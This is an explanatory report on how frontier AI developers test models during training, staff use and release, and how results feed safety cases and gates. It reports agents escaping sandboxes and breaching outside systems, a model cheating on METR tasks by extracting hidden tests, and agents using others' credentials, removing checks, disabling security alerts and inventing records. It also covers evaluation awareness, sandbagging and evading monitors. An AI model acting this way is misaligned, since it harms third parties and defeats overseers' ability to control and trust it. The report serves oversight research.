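# Layered evaluation in frontier AI development: how internal and external tests feed release decisions

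## What is tested before a release, when and by whom

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, test each model many times before releasing it to the public. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and restricted access. Developers run some evaluations during training, some before their own staff may use the model, and others before and after release. A round of testing or review by one group counts as a layer if its result can change what happens to the model. Some layers end at a gate, a point the model may not pass until a review approves it.

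In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on these evaluations. They also find no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Much therefore depends on which tests the developer ran, when, and who else took part.

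### From pre-training to general release

Development starts with pre-training, in which the developer trains a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The developer then refines the base model in post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specification, so testing begins long before the model is finished.

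Those early tests use checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. For example, before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it gave more than 100 outside testers access to several checkpoints over a number of months, according to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The checkpoints differed in how far training had gone and how mature the safeguards were, so a finding about one of them may not apply to the version that customers receive.

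A developer's staff may start using a model for real work after training, or during a pause in it. This internal deployment can happen months before a public release, or without one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company contains models in isolated computing environments during research, tests their behaviour and monitors them closely during staff use, and addresses misuse by outsiders once the model is on sale.

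Staff use also tests a model, and sometimes reveals problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was trained to work alone for long periods and opened to limited internal use. OpenAI suspended access after staff encountered failures that its evaluations had not caught. It then built new evaluations from those cases, added monitoring that covers the whole course of a task, and restored limited access.

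Customers get a system that combines the model with filters, an interface and often tools such as web search. Filters can block harmful output, but tools can let the model do things it could not do alone. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists new tools and longer inputs among the changes that call for a new test, even after release.

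Many developers release a model in steps, starting with a limited release to chosen customers and moving to a general release for ordinary customers. OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model it rates at the highest level of its cybersecurity scale. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that access went first to selected security partners, company security teams and trusted defenders. Testing continues after general release because developers keep changing their products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which accompanied an update to two models already on the market, gave new results on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), among other things.

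### What the tests look for

Evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards, and bad behaviour by the model itself. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Dangerous capability tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. UK AISI uses several methods. The cheapest is a set of questions, with the answers graded by another model against an expert's marking scheme. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model must find an item that evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. In a human uplift study, researchers compare people who use the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

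These methods require very different amounts of resources, so the institute arranged them in tiers. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including the report. If a result is worrying or surprising, manual work follows and takes about as long. If there is still cause for concern, the institute moves to full expert testing, which can take several weeks. This order saves resources, but a false negative in an early tier means the better tests never run. The institute lists how often this might happen among its open questions.

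A low score can also mean that the evaluators did not try hard enough. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test. For example, before scoring a model, evaluators may train it further on questions from the relevant field or connect it to software tools. When UK AISI wrote its account, before February 2025, it thought it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. But evaluators overstate a model's ability if they tune it on the same tasks they later score, so the institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

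Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that trigger required safeguards. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's determination that Astra and Sol both met this threshold and the higher "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

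Once a model crosses a threshold, developers turn to its safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, its members' policies usually call for measuring the capability, applying safeguards, and then judging whether they work and whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place, is acceptable. Safeguards are commonly tested by red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and search for weaknesses. For instance, a red team might spend days trying jailbreaks on a model that should refuse to discuss nerve agents.

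Capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. To learn what a model could do in the worst case, evaluators may have to remove or defeat its refusals, whereas a safeguard test needs the protections in place as customers will encounter them. A red team's failure to find a vulnerability is weak evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues point out that the team's members, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome.

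Behaviour tests examine what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes checks on whether agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) get round an explicit refusal of permission, take destructive actions, or hide from the user that something stopped them finishing a task. OpenAI runs fixed sets of such cases on successive models. It also monitors behaviour in training and in real use, and uses other AI agents to search for failures too rare to show up by chance.

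The main worry about this kind of test is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, although one would expect models to behave better when they notice a test. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. These results suggest that the scores are somewhat useful for ranking models but much less useful for predicting how often a given model will misbehave.

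### Who does the testing

The team that built the model and its colleagues in the same company do most of the testing. They know the system best and can test it at any point in training. They are also preparing for its launch, which is one reason to have people outside the company test it too.

A company may have a separate internal reviewer. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects.

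The remaining testers come from outside the developer: government bodies such as UK AISI, non-profits such as METR, and specialist firms. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes several roles for them. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claim with their own methods (which the Forum calls robustness), or supply expertise and extra people that the developer lacks. The Forum says this last role has less to do with evaluating the developer's claims. A list of outside testers in a launch document is therefore weak evidence of how many second opinions the developer obtained.

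Outside tests often take place close to the launch date. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard in the field, testers often need 20 or more. In a newer arrangement, outside assessors called embedded evaluators work within the developer's systems for a period. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that began such work in November 2026.

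### The documents that link tests to decisions

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that links test results to safeguards and decisions. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity with a model is acceptably safe. A developer might claim that a model cannot meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon, then set out its test results, assumptions and the conditions under which the claim holds. The aviation and nuclear power industries have long used such arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement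 learning run. It treats a full safety case as a goal to work towards, and doubts that one for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has separate sections on internal deployment, on biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities, and on safeguards. System cards are the main way the public learns about this testing, though NPR notes that they can give little detail about how the developer arrived at its results.

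### How staged testing began

OpenAI brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 from August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. At that time, no frontier developer had published a policy on how to respond to such findings.

METR introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy became the first pilot that September. In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park that November, OpenAI announced its own framework and a team to run it. It published the framework in December (OpenAI, 2025). The British institute began building its evaluation team in November 2023 and later tested several models before their release.

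In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen developers signed voluntary commitments to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models and to manage risk throughout development and deployment. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published policy. Nine of the twelve policies covered when or how often to run evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment. Only seven covered elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Without it, a test may understate what the model can do.

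The table shows how the stages usually fit together. They overlap in practice, and no developer has to follow exactly this order.

| Stage | What the tests cover | Who tests or reviews | Decision that the result feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | General ability at successive checkpoints | The team that builds the model | Whether to begin fuller tests of dangerous capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Unwanted behaviour as it emerges; dangerous capability at checkpoints | The building team, sometimes with outside red-teamers | Whether to continue, change or pause the training run |
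| Staff use | Behaviour before access and then during real work; monitoring and isolation | The building team and an internal reviewer | Whether to grant, limit or suspend staff access |
| Limited release | Dangerous capability against thresholds; safeguards of the complete system | The building team, an internal reviewer and outsiders | Which safeguards to require, and which customers to admit |
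| General release | Safeguards under attack by red teams; behaviour of the version meant for customers | The building team, an internal reviewer and outsiders | Whether to release, delay or keep access restricted |
| After release | Updates and new tools; misuse and failures in real use | The developer's monitoring staff and outsiders | Whether to retest, add safeguards or withdraw access |

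## Tests and reviews during training and before staff use a model

Apollo Research explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that external tests come too late for some dangers if they wait for the final checkpoint. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, warns that some of the gravest harm could come from a model that only the developer's staff can use. The danger also depends on the developer's procedures, for instance on whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs, and a test of the finished model reveals little about them.

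### How an unreleased model can do harm

Frontier models can do damage before their release because they now train and take tests as agents, whereas a model that only writes text can do little. A developer gives an agent a task, such as finding a flaw in software, and a computer to do it on. The computer sits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop the agent from affecting anything outside. If the sandbox has a gap, the agent can reach other people's systems while its developer believes it is only taking a test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compares this to a new aeroplane crashing onto people on the ground during a test flight.

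Staff use brings further dangers. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which lack the refusals of the public version, and a malicious employee could misuse one. Models also write much of the code that developers use to build the next model. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's code. A model could subtly mislead researchers by changing a few numbers or hiding an inconvenient result. Transformer describes such sabotage only as a possibility.

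Researchers and developers anticipated some of this. The three company policies in METR's first comparison set conditions for halting development, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed written safety arguments, mainly for internal deployment. But developers' commitments left them some discretion. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, says only that risk assessment "may" take place during development.

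### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running without their usual guardrails. The models left their isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Transformer calls this cheating, but METR, which investigated afterwards, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

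OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. OpenAI had monitors at the time, but they concentrated on staff use and frontier training runs and did not cover every run in which a model used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An evaluation could therefore run unmonitored.

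Better capability tests would probably not have helped. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, wrote the day after OpenAI's announcement that earlier tests and expert assessments had led it to expect models capable of such an attack. The isolation and monitoring were too weak for an ability that OpenAI could already expect.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but engineers can build a monitor to recognise an attack they have already studied, and the next attack may look different.

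The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) dates Anthropic's disclosure to 30 July and traces the misconfigured tests back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. The order of events suggests that Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing old tests rather than through a live alarm.

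On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training got past its network isolation and gained limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. This is better evidence about the monitoring system than the replay, because nobody had prepared it for this escape. The incident also shows that a model could still get out of the sandbox, even though OpenAI had strengthened it and attacked it with its own red teams only weeks before.

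OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work that summer and autumn. OpenAI described most of its pauses in its August post and gave the restart date of its largest run in *Path to Astra*. The length of the September pause comes from a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic described its pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

| When | What stopped | For how long |
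|---|---|---|
| Straight after the July discovery | OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly; OpenAI cleared other work case by case |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Until each piece of work met the rules; much of it was still on hold on 18 August |
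| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| From 20 September | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: external cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |

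Test results, not an escape, led to the Astra pause of 7 August, and Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack. After early evaluations of the model, which was still in development, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of its cybersecurity scale. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework then required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

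OpenAI tightened its rules immediately, before it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. This risked losing some weeks of work if the rating turned out lower, but waiting for confirmation would have left a model that did reach that level under weaker controls during those weeks.

### OpenAI's scheme of November 2026

OpenAI's scheme, published on 18 November, uses four layers of protection across three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment). A layer here is a kind of safeguard, not a round of testing. The post discusses sandboxing, monitoring, alignment (how far the model itself behaves as intended) and system-level controls around the model. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access. A model may move to the next stage only after a safety review.

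A model's access matters as much as its capabilities. The same model might be acceptable in a sealed sandbox but unacceptable with access to the company's code.

**Research.** At this stage, OpenAI is training and testing the model and knows least about how it behaves, so it relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Frontier training now takes place with no live internet access. The sandboxes give the model few privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the computer underneath, and outer barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

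OpenAI also evaluates the model itself during reinforcement learning, by counting signs of misbehaviour from one training step to the next. If a model starts to cheat more often halfway through a run, for example, the team can see when the change began. OpenAI uses these counts to decide whether to continue, change or pause the run.

The company also measures monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that fakes a result is easier to monitor if it writes "I will fake this result" in its reasoning.

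Once a model passes review, employees can use it for practical work. They may give it access to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. IT之家 lists the main dangers at this stage as attempts to get round security restrictions, data leaks, and sensitive information sent to unauthorised destinations. Because sandboxing now provides less protection, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring. It monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

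In one case a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications, so it disabled security alerts. A test designer might never have thought of that misunderstanding.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for rare failures. The agents change a task or its surroundings, watch how the model reacts, and adapt their next attempt. OpenAI says these audits have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. The company hopes to make them a core source of evidence.

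OpenAI also tests a new model on tasks from past sessions. The new model continues from the same point while another model simulates the replies of the software tools, so the work is realistic but requires no access to the real tools. However, a simulated tool may give inconsistent replies, which a capable model can use to detect the test.

**External deployment** gives people and organisations outside OpenAI access to the model. The model must then behave well in settings that OpenAI does not control, so alignment and system-level controls matter even more. The company says it monitors frontier models in most external settings, a weaker promise than the one it makes for internal tool use.

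The review between stages is the least clearly specified part of the scheme. OpenAI says its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of a board committee. This wording lets the company decide which determinations go to the group.

### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case needs a defined setting, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deployment in a given context. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply the idea to reinforcement learning runs, which come before any deployment. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* groups the guidelines under alignment, containment and monitoring. In effect, a developer has to defend one claim under each heading.

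The alignment claim is that training does not teach the model to misbehave. If a coding agent can get full marks by altering the tests instead of repairing the program, it will learn to alter tests, which is known as reward hacking. OpenAI asks developers to clean their training tasks, both with AI agents and by hand, and to adjust their automatic graders so that such tricks lose marks. Developers should also track how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress. The graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training could then teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning.

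Containment rests on the claim that a misbehaving model cannot escape. Developers test this by attacking the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model might touch. OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from the training run as attackers, since they have roughly the abilities that the sandbox must withstand. This exercise is itself risky, so it needs a safety analysis first.

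The monitoring claim is that someone will notice trouble and stop it in time. A developer should have a live monitor with high recall, meaning it misses very few real cases, even if it raises some false alarms. An urgent alert should reach a person on call and pause the run automatically. The developer should also store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them, so that an agent cannot hide what it did.

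The evidence for containment is the hardest to trust because it consists of failed attacks. The September escape came soon after OpenAI had hardened and red-teamed its research environments, so a safety case that rested mainly on the red team's failed attacks would have been wrong. A case that also relied on monitoring would have been stronger, because the monitor detected the escape.

OpenAI has since tied these documents to a technical control. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room blocks the request, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request.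 Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

That requirement covers more than the September guidelines, which applied only to reinforcement learning, because Control Room also handles evaluations and data processing. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation, so a rule limited to training runs would not have covered it.

Approval appears to remain inside OpenAI, though outsiders will see some of the underlying evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Access to the run does not by itself give METR the power to reject its safety case.

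### Early checks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their early checks more closely to capability thresholds. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for the company to make an "affirmative case" identifying the most immediate risks from models that pursue their own goals and explaining how it had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. The highest-risk cases would go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan.

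Like OpenAI's safety cases, these commitments require a reasoned argument or plan, not just a score. But OpenAI requires a review whenever a model moves to a new stage, whereas a threshold rule triggers one only after someone detects the dangerous ability. If evaluators fail to draw out that ability, the review may come late.

Thresholds have another limit before release, because a company must decide how securely to run a hacking test before it has the result. It has to estimate the model's ability from earlier models and simpler tests, and choose a sandbox to match.

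### What early gates cost

Developers can object that all this slows research, and the companies' own figures partly support this. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, meaning the running of a model to produce output. The percentage varies widely by type of work. It also applies only to monitored inference, so it does not mean that the company's total computing costs rise by 20%.

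Monitoring also takes staff time. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. A false alarm that they cannot rule out in time can therefore stop an expensive but harmless job.

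The pauses cost more than the routine checks. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. Much of this expense came from adding protections to systems that were already running. Engineers had to strengthen isolation, remove shared services and move work to new environments piece by piece. A developer that builds these protections before starting a large run should avoid part of that expense, though it will still pay for monitoring.

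Gates can also delay safety work. The September halt covered evaluations as well as training, so OpenAI could not run its usual tests on its most capable models during it. In August it had tried to limit this problem by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

Competition makes delays harder to accept. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, says that OpenAI presented its pause as a decision that put it at a competitive disadvantage, taken without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. The company wants common standards so that a more careful developer does not fall behind. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. At least two leading developers have accepted delays of weeks, but neither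 has published an estimate of how much money or progress it lost.

The evidence for the benefits of monitoring is limited to one live detection and one successful replay, but both suggest that it lets staff respond much sooner. In July, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the attack a week after it ended. In September, a person was looking at the alert after about 18 minutes. In the replayed case, even if staff had used their full half hour to check the alarm, they would have had more than a day left to stop the agents before the breach. The burden of running monitoring looks modest compared with the weeks of work OpenAI lost after July, but it may grow, because InfoCom also reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

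Some people want a longer wait before staff may use a model. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for instance if the developer needed the new model to counter one already causing damage.

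Training would continue during the wait, which limits the disruption. annawang decided against blocking the next round of training because that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. The proposal would give testers time to find slow or rare failures before a model gains access to a company's code and messages. It would not have prevented the July and September escapes, which happened during an evaluation and a training run, both of which the waiting period allows.

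## How test results become a judgement of risk

Reviewers must use the test scores to decide whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability and, if so, how much risk remains with the safeguards in place. They can rarely answer either question from the scores alone.

### Ruling a threshold out

Developers begin with cheap automated tests because a low score can end the inquiry early. For example, a risk threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen. A model that cannot answer basic questions about growing viruses is very unlikely to guide a novice through the work, so a low score rules out that the model has reached the threshold. A high score leaves the question open, because the model may know the textbook answers and still fail to notice that the novice's culture has gone wrong. The developer then needs slower and more expensive evidence, such as a human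 uplift study.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. If the model stays below it, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability. The group can also declare the threshold crossed, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or work by outside evaluators. Setting the threshold in advance matters because a team that chose it after seeing the results could place it just above the model's score.

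A developer also needs a rule for evidence that stays unclear. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, trials of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, and tests of whether it could help someone evade DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the level of danger its policy then called ASL-3, so it released the model with the safeguards for that level. This rule treats a model as having crossed the threshold when tests can't rule it out. It may impose needless restrictions, but it avoids releasing a dangerous model with too few safeguards because the tests were inconclusive.

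As models improve, more of them pass the simpler tests. Evaluators call a test saturated when every strong model passes it, and they can no longer use it to rule anything out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a simulated covert influence campaign, in which a helpful-only version of the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons not to declare the threshold crossed, but they do not make it less likely that the model has the ability.

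The opposite fault is a test so hard that even a dangerous model fails it. A low score on such a test does not rule out danger. The Frontier Model Forum advises outside reviewers to look for both faults, and for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none.

### Elicitation and the number of runs

A low score shows that a model is below a threshold only if the elicitation was thorough. OpenAI therefore tests models at their most capable settings, using versions that almost never refuse and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model. A model might also deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. In that case, OpenAI's framework calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper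 estimate of what the model can do.

The number of runs also limits the finding. Suppose a model tries to break into a test network in 20 independent runs and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 20 failures is (1 − p)^20. This probability is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, so the evaluators can rule out only success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence.

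A 14% chance of success per attempt would still be a serious danger, because an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper limit on the success rate per attempt below 1%, the evaluators would need 299 runs without a success.

However, more runs do not correct for poor elicitation. If all 20 runs used the same bad prompt, the success rate with a better prompt could be far above 14%.

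### How one scoring rule changed a result

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. This was unusually difficult for METR when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

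METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Sol sometimes put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored such attempts.

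| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Scoring cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly. Scoring it as success credits the model with work it avoided, although finding an exploit also takes skill. Excluding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

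METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. The inference is reasonable, but METR's main test contributed little to it.

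METR could be more confident in its judgement of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk incremental improvement. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was under six hours, so the judgement depended less on the exact figure.

Correcting for loopholes sometimes changes a score very little. Anthropic found unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark. After corrections, one score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% and another from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the second score, Anthropic closed the leaks and reran the 11 affected problems, and the model still solved eight. Where evaluators have time, rerunning problems this way is better than choosing a scoring rule, because it tests whether the model can do the task without the shortcut.

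### Why Anthropic's models reach CB-1 but not CB-2

Assessing the risk from biological and chemical weapons takes more judgement because no test comes close to covering the whole task of making one. Anthropic uses two thresholds. As *CB Threat Models* sets out, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons.

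Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold because the model gave specific, practical information that could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic has since treated Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Once the safeguards exist, applying them to another strong model is easier than proving that the model does not need them.

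Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same finding on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later it reached the same finding on Opus 5.5, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences between the two models, and no improvement in several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

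The November tests of Mythos 5.2 give a better idea of those weaknesses. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants used the model on demanding scientific problems. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

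By those figures, the model is a powerful research assistant, but its plans were poor. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant and overestimating how new a minor variation was. A team with a leading specialist could correct such mistakes, but one that needed the model to replace the specialist probably could not. The results therefore support a finding that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2.

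That conclusion depends on how Anthropic words the threshold, and the wording has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the older text concerned help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new text requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. But a model that lets a team do 15 days' work in 16 hours seems closer to the old description than the new one.

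thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher result would have crossed it. thezvi also doubts that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance. An indicative threshold like OpenAI's would partly answer the complaint. Anthropic could, for instance, name a feasibility score beforehand that would lead it to treat a model as having CB-2 capabilities.

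### Testing for a doubling in the pace of AI research

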